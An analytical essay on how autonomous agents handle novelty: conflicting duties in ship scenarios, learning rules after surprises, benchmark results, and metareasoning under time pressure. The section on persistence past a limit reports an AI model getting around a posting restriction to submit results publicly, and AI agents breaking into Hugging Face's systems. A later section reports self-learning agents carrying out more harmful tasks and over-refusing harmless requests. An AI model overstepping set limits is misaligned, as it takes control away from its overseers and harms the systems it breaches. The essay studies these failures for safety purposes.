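The ship has an urgent order to return to base. A sailor falls overboard unnoticed, and the agent discovers the loss when the ship is 20 nautical miles from port. The sailor is somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. Ignoring differences in fuel use, the ship has fuel for about 40 miles, so it can go back 10 miles and then travel the 30 miles to port. Going back 15 miles would require fuel for 50 miles. The ship can therefore search only about half of the area, and the rescue itself takes more time and fuel.

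Jones and colleagues first gave the agent a cost-benefit policy that weighs rescuing the sailor against returning to port. They ran 1,000 simulated cases, varying the relative importance of the two goals and how close to its fuel limit the ship could go. Depending on these settings, the ship rescued the sailor in about 30 to 44 per cent of cases and reached port in about 85 to 100 per cent. A middle setting looked best, because settings that allowed more searching added few rescues and prevented many returns.

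But the ship sometimes turned back after it had spotted the sailor. This violates a widely held norm that rescue becomes a duty once the person is in sight. A fixed weighting of rescue against return can't express that duty, because the weighting has to change when the sailor is spotted.

A small change to the policy solves this. The ship turns back at 93 per cent of its absolute limit unless it has found the sailor, in which case it completes the rescue first. This achieved nearly the same rates of rescue and return as the cost-benefit policy, probably because turning back a little earlier from hopeless searches leaves a reserve for the few cases in which the ship spots the sailor late.

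This duty is unusually easy to respect in the simulation because, by design, the ship can always rescue a sailor it has spotted if it stays long enough. In a real storm, it might wait beside someone it can't get aboard until it has too little fuel to reach port, endangering anyone already aboard. Spotting a sailor makes a rescue much more likely, which is a reason to stay even though unseen sailors are in just as much danger.

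The case also shows that perseverance should allow for interruptions. The ship suspends its order, saves the sailor if it can, and then resumes the journey.

### Four attacks and one ship

In the next scenario, the ship protects a shipping lane, and pirates attack four merchant vessels at once. The ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its duties doesn't help because all four attacks call for the same duty, so the agent has to weigh costs and benefits. Jones and colleagues compare three strategies: go to the nearest attack, go to the vessel with the highest ransom value, or go where the ship's arrival is expected to save the most ransom.

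The simulated attacks last up to 30 minutes, and 95 per cent succeed if nobody intervenes. If the chance of boarding is the same every minute, the chance that pirates have not yet boarded after t minutes is 0.05^(t/30). Since 5 per cent of attacks fail anyway, the expected gain from going to a vessel is

(0.05^(t/30) − 0.05) × ransom.

Suppose the nearest vessel is 5 minutes away and worth $2 million in ransom, another is 10 minutes away and worth $4 million, and the richest is 20 minutes away and worth $9 million. Their expected gains are about $1.11 million, $1.27 million and $0.77 million. If the fourth vessel has a lower expected gain, the best choice is the one 10 minutes away, which an agent would miss if it simply chose the nearest or the richest vessel.

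Across 1,000 simulated cases, the expected-gain strategy avoided more ransom than the other two. This was almost certain, since the test measured ransom avoided and only this strategy used all the information that determines it. Its advantage also depends on that information being right, as a variation on the scenario shows.

In this variation, command has recently sent a memo reporting that merchant ships of all sizes, not just the largest tankers, are now being fitted with water cannons, which let a crew defend itself reasonably well. An agent that ignored the memo sometimes protected ships that could have defended themselves and left others exposed, so it avoided less ransom than it expected. In the example above, if the vessel 10 minutes away has a cannon that defeats nine in ten otherwise successful attacks, the gain from going there falls to about 0.13 million. The ship should then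 go to the nearest vessel, if that vessel has no cannon.

The agent has no experience of the cannons' effect, so it must decide whether to trust the memo. Jones and colleagues argue that the agent should give an official memo more weight than a social media post. Pirates would have a reason to forge such a memo, so the agent also needs a way to verify where it came from.

In a last scenario, which was not simulated, the ship has a duty to deal with both a pirate attack and an unidentified object drifting nearby. If it leaves the object, it may never find it again. But it has a small aerial drone, normally used to track lifeboats, that can mark the object with a beacon. The ship can then stop the pirates and inspect the object later. This is the best form of perseverance, because the agent finds an action that lets it fulfil both duties.

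### The knowledge an agent needs

Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge from these scenarios. The first four concern the world, and the other three are metaknowledge, which helps the agent decide what other knowledge to trust and use.

| Kind of knowledge | What the agent must know or be able to do | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and frames | Know its constraints, and be able to treat a duty as a cost or a cost as a duty | 3 |
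| Expressive preferences | Rank constraints according to their type, their source and the exact circumstances | 3, 4 |
| Action affordances | Know what its actions can achieve outside their usual context | 3 |
| Dynamic situation model | Update its picture of the situation and its expectations | 3 |
| Information quality | Judge how reliable a piece of information is | 3 |
| Mitigation utility | Judge whether some information or strategy would help to settle the conflict | 4 |
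| Conflict structure | Identify the type of conflict, and whether it involves different constraints or several cases of one | 2, 5 |

They claim all seven are necessary, but not that the seven are enough for every conflict. None of the ten earlier approaches they compared fully covered mitigation utility or conflict structure. The scenarios assume that the agent already has the relevant knowledge at hand. On a real ship, an agent might have a minute to find the memo about water cannons among thousands of others.

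Jones and colleagues relied on analysis, rather than a study of people, to judge what people would expect. They say the scenarios are simple enough that the relevance of each piece of information is evident. That is convincing for the sailor, since few people would defend a ship that sailed away from someone it could see. It is less convincing for the pirates, because many people might want the ship to protect the largest crew or the most vulnerable vessel, and ransom measures neither. A survey could test this fairly cheaply and should be done before anyone builds such preferences into a ship.

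### Persistence past a limit

The main objection to R7 is that a persistent agent may break limits that its principals, the people it acts for, want it to keep. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model got around its restrictions and submitted the results publicly.

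In the terms of Jones and colleagues, these were contradictory constraints, and the model needed a preference for its user's instruction over the benchmark's. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after training it further and adding a monitor that can interrupt a run.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident.

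R7 doesn't distinguish between accidental and deliberate obstacles. A jammed door and a locked door both stop a robot, but only the first is a problem for it to solve. In the altered terminal tasks that Singh and colleagues built, the agents were right to work around an unexpected text encoding, because it wasn't there to keep them out. When an agent characterises an obstacle, it should therefore consider whether someone put it there as a limit. If the agent can't tell, it should treat the obstacle as deliberate and ask.

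The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. If its training rewards only finished tasks, it gets no reward for stopping at a limit but may get the full reward for getting past it. Developers who want the agent to persevere should also reward it for accurately reporting that a task can't be done within the rules.

### Which requirement should yield

Wray and colleagues do not rank their requirements, but their text supports putting R1 (survival) before R7. Their opening aims and their conclusion both list survival first and resuming the task last. This order is weak evidence by itself, but they also attach the condition "when feasible and apt" only to resuming the task. That is stronger evidence, because it implies that an agent should sometimes not resume.

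The case for putting R1 ahead of R7 is strongest when R1 covers harm to people. An agent should not endanger bystanders to finish a delivery. The case is weaker when R1 covers the machine's own survival, because its owners may reasonably decide to lose a rescue robot to save someone. The owners should make that decision, not the robot.

Human authority has no place among the eight requirements, but Jones and colleagues treat orders and laws as constraints alongside the agent's other goals, and they refer to the benefits of justified deviations from constraints. The sailor shows why they don't want simple obedience, because a ship that followed its order to the letter would leave him to drown. But the ship postpones its task to save a life, whereas OpenAI's model broke a limit to complete its task. A rule can allow the first and forbid the second:

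*Consider only actions that stay within the limits people have set and whose risk of serious harm is acceptable. Among these, choose the one that best advances the task, unless someone needs rescuing first.*

If no permitted action advances the task, the agent should suspend it and report why. R7 still requires the agent to look for a permitted action before suspending the task, as the ship did with the drone and the beacon.

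The hardest cases are those in which obeying a limit endangers someone. Suppose an autonomous ship must stay inside a patrol zone, and it sees a sailor in the water a mile beyond the boundary. If the limit is absolute, the sailor may drown. If the ship may leave whenever it judges that a life is at stake, the limit depends on the ship's judgement in the situations where that judgement is least reliable, and pirates could lure it away with a dummy in a life jacket. If its radio works, the ship can ask whether to leave. Otherwise, it needs an exception that its owners wrote beforehand, such as permission to go up to five miles outside the zone for a person it has confirmed is in the water.

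## Learning from the episode before it recurs

Owners can write an exception for a sailor outside the patrol zone only if they anticipate the case, and often nobody does until it has happened once. The agent should then do better next time, and R8 (efficient improvement) requires it to improve after only a few exposures. To improve, it must be able to change its strategies, as R5 (the open world) requires.

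Wray and colleagues don't put a number on "a few", but R1 (survival) rules out learning through repeated failures that could destroy the agent. They therefore reject agents that at first treat a new situation as familiar and adjust gradually. This approach may be acceptable in training, but it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### What to learn and what to record

Suppose the driverless forklift has slid on oil, stopped safely and found another route. It could learn a better detector, which recognises the sheen of oil before the wheels reach it, or a better world model, which predicts a longer stopping distance on oil. It could also learn a better response, such as turning into the next aisle without stopping first.

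An agent can learn one of these without the others. If the forklift has only a better detector, it will notice the next spill earlier but still have to work out what to do. A better response alone won't help until the forklift has started to slide, because it won't know before then to use that response.

Each kind of learning needs its own records. To improve the detector, developers need the raw camera images from before the alarm, which show what the oil looked like while the forklift could still avoid it. The software's labels can't replace these images, because the software had no feature for oil and may have recorded only "floor". The forklift should therefore always keep the last half-minute or so of sensor data, and save it when something goes wrong.

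Improving the model requires a record of what the forklift predicted, what it did and what happened, which here was half a metre of extra sliding. Improving the response also requires a record of the actions the forklift considered and rejected, and of what happened afterwards to its load, its delivery and anyone nearby. Almohammadi and colleagues use two signals, surprise and regret. Surprise can be read directly from a log, but regret depends on an action the agent never took, so someone has to estimate it by simulation or judgement.

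### Changing the rules after two failures

Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, present an agent called WorldCloner. It lives in a small simulated grid where, for example, it must pick up a yellow key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. It works as follows:

1. During training, it writes rules that state a condition, an action and an effect. One rule might say that unlocking the door while holding the yellow key opens it. A neural network separately learns the policy.
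2. Once its performance has settled, it stops learning and compares what happens with what the rules predict.
3. It starts learning again if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions keep failing in the same state.
4. It revises the rules by adding a new one, widening the conditions of an old one, or splitting a rule that now gives a wrong prediction.
5. It rehearses in the revised model and trains its policy on a mixture of 60 per cent real and 40 per cent imagined experience.

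Suppose a blue key now opens the door instead of the yellow one. After the yellow key fails, the agent replaces its old rule with one that predicts no effect. It then repeatedly imagines walking to the door and failing to get through, so its policy assigns less value to going there and it explores more. When it eventually tries the blue key, it writes a new rule from that single success.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard learning method without a world model, and DreamerV2, which has a neural world model and trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. The table shows how many real steps each needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

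| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner beat PPO every time. DreamerV2 adapted faster to the new key, but it needed 382 million policy updates to WorldCloner's 1.6 million.

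WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, but its neural policy takes about a million steps to adapt, which would be more than a day at ten steps a second. The policy is slow because it has to learn from many examples what is already in the rule. An agent that planned directly from its rules could avoid the lava as soon as it corrected the rule, much as the Monopoly agent used the corrected jail fine in its next moves.

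The trigger is a more serious problem for R1. Because it requires two failures in a row, an agent has to walk into lava that has become deadly twice before it starts to learn. A simulated agent gets a new episode after each death, but a real robot would survive both failures only one time in four if each had an even chance of destroying it. Waiting for a second failure makes sense in a noisy world because it reduces false alarms. If chance breaks a correct rule once in 1,000 predictions, a trigger that needs one failure gives a false alarm about every 1,000 steps, while one that needs two in a row does so about every million.

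An agent could avoid this by requiring less evidence for caution than for learning. After one bad surprise, it could take its default action and stop repeating what it had just done. Before changing its rules permanently, it could gather more evidence from a safer test, as the forklift did by braking gently on clean floor.

### Starting a learner when a plan breaks

WorldCloner retrains its whole policy after a change. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the agent's plan and learns a replacement only for the step that fails. In its simulated world, which resembles Minecraft, the agent breaks trees for wood, makes planks and sticks, extracts rubber and finally builds a pogo stick.

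After each step, the agent checks whether the expected effect occurred. If it didn't, the agent looks for a substitute it learned earlier. If it has none, it starts a reinforcement learner that tries to reach any state from which the planner can finish the original task. The learner earns 1,000 points for success and loses one point for most other steps. It loses 350 points if it gets past the failed step in a way that puts the goal out of reach, for instance by wasting materials. It favours new objects, new actions and the action that failed, on the assumption that something new caused the problem. Once it succeeds reliably, the agent saves the new behaviour and returns to its plan.

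In the hardest test, the agent could get rubber only from a new kind of tree, by standing one block away and placing a tap beside it. The planner could not represent standing one block away, but the learner found the right position by trial and error. The version with the most selective exploration adapted in about 28,500 steps and then succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Two methods that started from the agent's old policy never converged on a solution.

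In the other four tests, the same version took between 2,350 and 8,610 steps, compared with 68,600 to 808,000 for the two rival methods. But favouring new things didn't always help. When the agent had to scrape planks from trees instead of breaking them, ordinary exploration took 1,720 steps and reached a 96 per cent success rate, while the selective version took 6,820 steps and reached 86 per cent.

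These numbers depend on the learner restarting the task in every episode, which lets it ruin its materials many times before it finds the answer. A forklift can't drop its load that often. The learner also starts learning only when a step fails outright. If the forklift slides but still reaches the shelf, the step has had its expected effect, so the agent learns nothing from the slide.

Even after learning, the agent tries its old action first and uses the substitute only when the old one fails, because it hasn't learned to recognize the situation in advance. This does little harm when the agent is tapping a tree, but a forklift built this way would slide on every spill before using the substitute.

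### Measuring improvement

Langley proposes a novelty response curve, which plots an agent's performance over time and marks each point where the environment changes. Performance should drop after a change and recover as the agent adapts, so a series of changes produces a scalloped line. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which describes the testbed later used for WorldCloner, defines four measures of a single dip in such a curve. The paper applies these measures to a PPO agent that trained for 500,000 steps before a different key began to open the door.

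| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Score just after the change, before any new learning, minus the score of an agent acting at random | 0.0531 |
| One-shot adaptive performance | Score after one episode in the changed world | 0.22 |
| Adaptive efficiency | Steps in the changed world until performance settles | About 300,000 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | Final score minus the score of an agent acting at random | 0.8 |

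An agent acting at random scored zero here. After the change, the curve falls to about 0.05, reaches 0.22 after one episode and levels off at 0.8, which is lower than before the change. The first 500,000 steps took nearly 2,000 episodes. If the average episode length stayed the same, recovery took about 1,200 more episodes, far more than the few exposures that R8 allows.

Averaging performance curves from several runs can mislead. Testers should introduce changes at random times so that the agent can't anticipate them, but then the dips in performance don't line up. If one run dips at step 1,000 and another at step 2,000, their average shows two shallow dips, although each run had a single deeper one. Stretching the runs to align the dips would hide how fast each agent recovered. Langley suggests separately measuring how long the agent takes to detect the change and how fast it improves afterwards.

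None of these measures counts damage. An agent that wrecked itself three times before recovering could have the same curve as one that never did, because the simulator starts another episode after each wreck. A test of R8 should plot performance against the number of encounters with the changed situation and report serious failures separately.

### Recovery and antifragility

Some researchers want agents to do more than recover their earlier performance. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed open-world learner should be antifragile, meaning that it adapts quickly to adverse events and becomes better at handling them, as the immune system does. *Position* (2025), which applies the idea to AI safety, describes an antifragile system as one that uses unexpected events to expand the range of conditions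 in which it is safe. It acknowledges that AI has so far shown only "glimpses" of related behaviour.

Some of the published curves rise above their starting level because the world became easier. WorldCloner's score went from 0.972 to 0.991 after deadly lava became safe. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) reports that some exploration methods also improved on their earlier performance after such a change, while others never discovered the shortcut. When lava became deadly, WorldCloner's score fell from 0.992 to 0.972, and after the change of key it returned almost exactly to its old level.

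To show antifragility, researchers would have to expose one group of agents to an adverse change, leave a second group alone, and compare how both cope with a different adverse change. The WorldCloner and RAPid-Learn experiments don't make this comparison. The nearest evidence comes from the altered terminal tasks, where training on broken assumptions helped a small language model handle new broken assumptions but helped much less on tasks from another collection. The evidence therefore supports the claims that agents can recover and that practice on similar changes helps somewhat, but not the claim that adversity makes agents better in general.

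Agents can also learn the wrong lessons, just as immune systems sometimes learn to attack harmless things such as pollen.

### Wrong lessons and lost skills

An agent that survives by luck may conclude that it acted well. Suppose swerving around a spill tips a forklift's load one time in five. If 1,000 forklifts each try it once, about 800 will record a success. If each learns only from its own attempt, those 800 will swerve again at the next spill, and about 160 will tip their loads. Pooling the records would reveal the true risk, and so would recording how close each load came to tipping, because a near miss should count as a warning.

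New learning can also overwrite old skills. Neural networks are prone to this, and the usual tests for adaptation may not reveal it. Balloch and colleagues explain in the NovGrid paper that these tests score the agent only on the changed world, whereas tests of continual learning also return to earlier tasks. An agent could learn to use the blue key, forget how to use the yellow one and still get a perfect score. RAPid-Learn reduces this risk by storing the new behaviour alongside the old one. A tester can check for forgetting by changing the lock back so that it needs the yellow key again.

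The third risk is that an agent that keeps learning may behave differently a month after a regulator or owner tests and approves it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured this in language-model agents that save short lessons from past tasks and retrieve relevant ones for new tasks. The underlying models did not change.

The agents gathered experience from harmless tasks on websites or in simulated homes. The table shows the percentage of harmful test tasks they carried out before and after gaining this experience. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench test web agents, and SafeAgentBench tests household agents.

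| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
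| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 figures rose, and longer prompts don't explain the increase. In a separate test with agents that kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37 to 51 per cent with saved lessons, but only to 38 per cent with extra instructions of the same length instead. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents learned from the lessons how to carry on with a task, but not when to refrain.

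Part of the rise reflects greater competence. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, the main cause was a saved lesson that helped the agent format its output correctly. Formatting errors had previously stopped it from finishing. An agent that fails to do harm only because of a formatting error was never safe, but such cases make the loss of restraint look larger than it was. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may give different figures.

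Adding memories of refused tasks largely held down the rise, but it also made the agents refuse more harmless requests. An agent that learns from its own record therefore needs examples of both stopping and continuing, each with the reason it was right. Its owners should also repeat the original safety tests after it has learned, since testing the unchanged model would have missed the whole effect.

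### Learning by the makers

People can also learn from an episode on an agent's behalf. When Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one of its cars drove into floodwater, one incident changed the behaviour of a whole fleet, which no agent learning alone could do. But the recall only made the cars avoid likely floods.

An event also recurs much sooner for a fleet than for a single car. If each of those 3,791 cars met a flooded road once in five years, the fleet would meet about two a day. The makers would have only hours to respond to the first flood before the second.

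*Diviner* (2026) describes a software agent that looks for the causes of failures in large computing systems. After one type of incident, experts wrote checks for the agent to run, such as looking for recent changes and unusual traffic. The agent applied these checks to new evidence in later investigations, and reviews after each repair added what was missing. After several rounds, the agent traced the source of further incidents within minutes and gave its findings and supporting evidence to human responders to check. This account comes from the developers and covers only one type of incident, but it shows people and an agent improving a response together without letting the agent rewrite its own rules.

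Makers can learn only from incidents they hear about. In Almohammadi and colleagues' design, repeated surprises prompt engineers to revise their list of what can go wrong. Someone must also judge what happened. *AIR* (2026) tests how well coding, household and computer-using agents detect and respond to incidents. It relied on people to decide whether an incident had occurred and whether the agent had responded reasonably. A vehicle on the sea floor has nobody to do this, so it must learn more by itself.

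With central learning, a bad update reaches every machine at once. A company can limit the harm by sending the update to a few vehicles first, but the rest then stay exposed to the original problem for longer.

When people are available to consult, an agent could become more cautious without approval but need their approval to become less cautious. The forklift that slid on oil could close the aisle and warn the other forklifts within seconds, but wait to try crossing oil at low speed until someone has tested it. Temporary restrictions should also expire or come up for review. Otherwise, restrictions from minor incidents would accumulate over a few years and leave the forklifts with few usable aisles.

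## Matching the response to the time available, and meeting all the requirements at once

A forklift that needs approval before it crosses spilled oil can wait for hours, but one that is sliding towards a person has perhaps a second to react. R6 (adapt at any timescale) requires the same agent to cope with both. The agent therefore needs metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason, including whether to act now or think longer.

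### When thinking longer pays

Russell and Wefald set out a theory of such choices in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). An agent should keep thinking only while it expects a better action to be worth more than the delay costs. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* writes this as a difference, for cases in which benefits and costs simply add up:

value of more thinking = expected gain from a better action − cost of the extra thinking

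*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a book chapter on the theory, lists two situations in which thinking isn't worthwhile: when the loss from the delay outweighs the gain, and when the computation can't make a difference. For example, a driver who would brake for either a dog or a suitcase gains nothing by working out which is in the road.

Suppose a drone's rotor starts to fail above a park. If the drone lands on the grass immediately, it has a 70 per cent chance of landing safely. If it spends three seconds planning a better approach, the plan works 95 per cent of the time, provided the drone is still high enough to carry it out. Let q be the chance that it is. Waiting is better if

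0.95q > 0.70, or q > 0.74.

The drone should plan at 100 metres, where q may be close to 1. At 10 metres, with the same rotor, software and plan, q might be 0.5. Planning would then give a 48 per cent chance of a safe landing, so the drone should land at once.

A fixed time limit can't suit both. If the opportunity is equally likely to disappear in any given second, a three-second wait is worthwhile only if the opportunity lasts at least about ten seconds on average. Waiting succeeds 52 per cent of the time when the average is five seconds, and 90 per cent when it is a minute.

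The threshold also depends on how much damage each kind of failure does. A bad landing on the grass might only bend a rotor, while a drone that runs out of height crashes. If the crash does ten times as much damage, waiting is better only when q exceeds about 97.5 per cent. An agent that compared only success rates would wait too often, and would violate R1 (survival) to improve its average success rate.

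Estimating q takes time too, and a drone that calculated exactly how long to think could use up its three seconds on the calculation. It needs a rough estimate it can make almost at once, such as its height divided by its rate of descent.

### Buying time to think

An agent can also act so that q stays high while it thinks. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a robot controller called AESOP that does this. It has three parts:

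1. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists from the robot's ordinary operation. If nothing stored is similar enough, it raises an alarm.
2. The alarm starts a slow reasoner, a large language model that receives the description and decides whether the robot should carry on or go to one of several recovery areas, such as a field where a drone can land.
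3. A planner keeps the recovery areas within reach until the answer arrives.

The planner works out one route to each recovery area, but requires all the routes to share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model should need to respond. The robot can follow these shared steps before its destination is decided. In practice, this rule usually makes the robot slow down. If the model classifies the strange object as harmless, the robot resumes its task.

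Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will be in the chosen area after the alarm within the length of the planned routes plus one step. The proof assumes that the model returns an output within K steps, that the robot moves as predicted, and that it had a recovery route at the start.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the recovery area the language model chose. A planner that prepared recovery routes but did not allow for the model's delay reached it in 23 per cent of flights, and one that looked for a route only after detecting danger reached it in 15 per cent. These figures do not measure whether the model chose well.

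In a separate test with written descriptions of scenes an air taxi might meet, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and recognised 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies, but it also called for an unnecessary intervention in 10 per cent of the harmless ones. When it had to answer at once, it recognised only 65 per cent of the dangerous anomalies.

GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason step by step when the drone's onboard computer queried it over the network. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds but called for an intervention in 28 per cent of harmless cases. The simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds, a figure from another study of GPT-4, so its perfect score does not apply to step-by-step reasoning, which gave the best judgements. Newer models may be faster, but a developer still has to choose between speed and more careful reasoning.

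In a test on a real drone with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the slow reasoner, a keyboard on the ground set off the detector. The model classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the drone used an alternative, and when both spots were taken, it hovered in a holding area. This is a small demonstration of R7 (perseverance), because the drone returned to its task unless there was a reason to give it up.

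AESOP still depends on its designers to choose the recovery areas by hand, and an unforeseen event such as a flood could make one of those areas unsafe. The designers also set K in advance, and Sinha and colleagues don't say what the robot should do if the answer is late. In the tests on written scenes, the detector's threshold flagged about one ordinary scene in 20, so a robot in a changing environment might often slow down unnecessarily.

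The same choice between speed and judgement arises in later work on robot monitors. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose models turn images and instructions directly into actions, warns that the delay while a monitor diagnoses a problem may cause the collision it should prevent. The survey describes simple, fast monitors, including one that returns the robot to a safe state whenever the robot physically stalls, and slower ones that reason about misunderstandings. *ReAP* (2026) mentions a system called Sentinel, which uses a vision-language model to judge progress and a separate check to test whether the robot's actions are consistent.

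A monitor can also predict failure without producing any text. The one in *Foresight* (2026) takes about 183 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor. In that time, a forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels about 37 centimetres. The monitor runs once every 16 control steps, so if a problem starts just after a check, the monitor can't detect it until the next one.

### Metareasoning in software agents

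Software agents often have more time but a limited budget of computation. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, tested whether such agents do better when a separate controller manages their work. The controller repeats four stages. It assesses what the agent has established so far, proposes what to do next, evaluates which proposal is worth its cost, and sends the chosen work to other model calls, which they call workers. Every call comes out of one budget:

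calls left next = calls left now − controller's calls − workers' calls

The researchers compared this agent with one that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call. They tested both with three language models on four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks allowed 100 calls per problem. The fourth, ProgramBench, allowed 1,200 calls to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read. The agent with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 9.2 points.

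At smaller budgets the extra thinking could do harm. The table shows scores on ProgramBench for Anthropic's model Opus 4.8.

| Budget | Direct choice | Separate controller |
|---|---|---|
| 400 calls | 62.7% | 56.6% |
| 1,200 calls | 65.3% | 67.2% |

The theory of metareasoning predicts this. Managing the work uses calls, and only a long run saves enough calls to make up for them. An agent that always used the controller would therefore do worse on short tasks, so something has to decide whether to use it.

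With GPT-5.5, the direct agent also used only about 18 per cent of its 1,200 calls on ProgramBench and scored 63.7 per cent. The agent with the controller used nearly all of its budget and scored 71.5 per cent. Some failures of perseverance may therefore come from stopping too early rather than running out of ideas. But persistence alone doesn't explain the gains, since the direct agent with Opus 4.8 made twice as many calls with the largest budget as with the smallest, but improved by less than 3 points.

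We can learn little about emergencies from this experiment, because the budget is measured in model calls, not seconds, and nothing in the tasks gets worse while the agent thinks. Dahal and colleagues point out that equal numbers of calls can take different amounts of time. The comparison also changes several things at once, including the stages, the memory and the amount of history the controller reads, so we can't tell which of them helped. The experiment does support half of R6, that agents can use extra time better if they reason about how to use it.

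### The audit of existing methods

Wray and colleagues compared seven existing approaches with their requirements. The last column of the table checks each verdict.

| Approach | Requirements it fails, according to Wray and colleagues | Does the verdict hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | R5 (open world) | Only if the agent cannot also learn |
| Extended deliberation | R6 (any timescale), R7 (perseverance), R1 (survival) | Yes for R6 when time is short. R1 and R7 depend on how much the agent already knows |
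| Default fallback | R8 (efficient improvement), and R7 if it abandons the task | Only for an agent that has nothing else |
| Return to familiar states | R2 (irreversibility), R8, and possibly R7 | Yes for R2, because the way back may be gone. R7 depends on where the goal is |
| Slow learning | R1 | Yes, and R8 belongs here too |
| Choosing a response by type of novelty | R6, and R1 where survival is at stake | Yes, if the type alone decides |
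| Deliberation up to a limit, then a fallback | R6, R8 | Yes for R6 if the limit is fixed. R8 only if no other part of the agent learns |

For extended deliberation, the table corrects the paper's apparent misprint of R8 for R7.

The two combinations come closest to meeting all the requirements. HYDRA and the neurosymbolic framework published in 2024 identify the kind of novelty and then choose how to adapt. Wray and colleagues object that the same kind of novelty can call for different responses. A forklift has time to plan a new route around oil 20 metres ahead but not 2 metres ahead, and an agent that considers only the type "new substance on the floor" will treat both cases alike. In the drone example, no single limit on planning time was right at both heights, which confirms their objection to the other combination.

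The main weakness of the audit is that Wray and colleagues judge parts as if they were whole agents, as they did with the fixed fallback. They conclude that no existing approach, including combinations, meets every requirement, but they have shown this only for the seven approaches as described. An agent that combined broad knowledge, a quick fallback, deliberation with a flexible limit and a fast learner would avoid most of their objections, although its parts might not work together.

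The audit also lists no shortcomings under R3 (many objectives) or R4 (partial observability) for any of the seven approaches. It is hard to believe that all seven meet these requirements, so the audit probably didn't test them. Sinha and colleagues' drone looked strong on survival and timing, but that experiment hardly tested R3 or R4 either, because the drone had one task and, in simulation, received ready-made scene descriptions.

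AESOP is not in the audit, but it would do well. It keeps the robot safe while the slow reasoner runs, returns to the task when it can, and uses the time the situation allows, up to a fixed bound. It fails R8 because it keeps no record of the keyboard. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn from the slow reasoner's verdicts, so that the same harmless object wouldn't interrupt the robot twice.

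### Appraisal as a quick estimate

Wray and colleagues propose that agents use appraisals, which are quick, general judgements of a situation, to help choose how to decide. The idea comes from psychological theories of emotion. In these theories, people judge how new an event is, how well it fits their goals and how much control they have over it, and these judgements together produce an emotion. An unexpected event that a person can't control may bring relief if it suits her goals and fear if it doesn't. Some combinations of judgements also tend to produce certain actions. For example, people tend to turn towards or approach something new that is probably relevant to their goals.

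An agent would need the judgements, because they apply in any domain, but it would not need the emotions. "Urgent" means the same for a forklift, a drone and a program that books flights, though each would need different evidence to recognise urgency. The agent would make these appraisals alongside its normal reasoning, and metareasoning would use them to choose between, say, a simple rule and a long search for a plan.

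Suppose the forklift starts to slide on oil. The situation is new, urgent and bad for its goals, and the forklift has little control, so it uses its simplest safe response and brakes. Once it has stopped, the situation is still new but no longer urgent, so the forklift can test its brakes, look for another route and ask someone about the spill.

The appraisals correspond fairly closely to the quantities in the drone example. Urgency is a rough estimate of q, the chance that the opportunity will last. Control is a rough estimate of how likely the available actions are to succeed. The effect on goals indicates how bad a failure would be, and the agent can use novelty to judge how far to trust the other three. In this reading, appraisal is a way to get the inputs for metareasoning that takes little computation, so the agent has them before time runs out.

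The next table gives the contribution that Wray and colleagues expect for each requirement, and a condition that each one depends on.

| Requirement | Expected contribution | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Survival | A judgement of low control or high threat leads to fast, safety-seeking action | The agent can sense the threat |
| R2. Irreversibility | Control indicates what the agent can and cannot change | The agent knows which effects are permanent |
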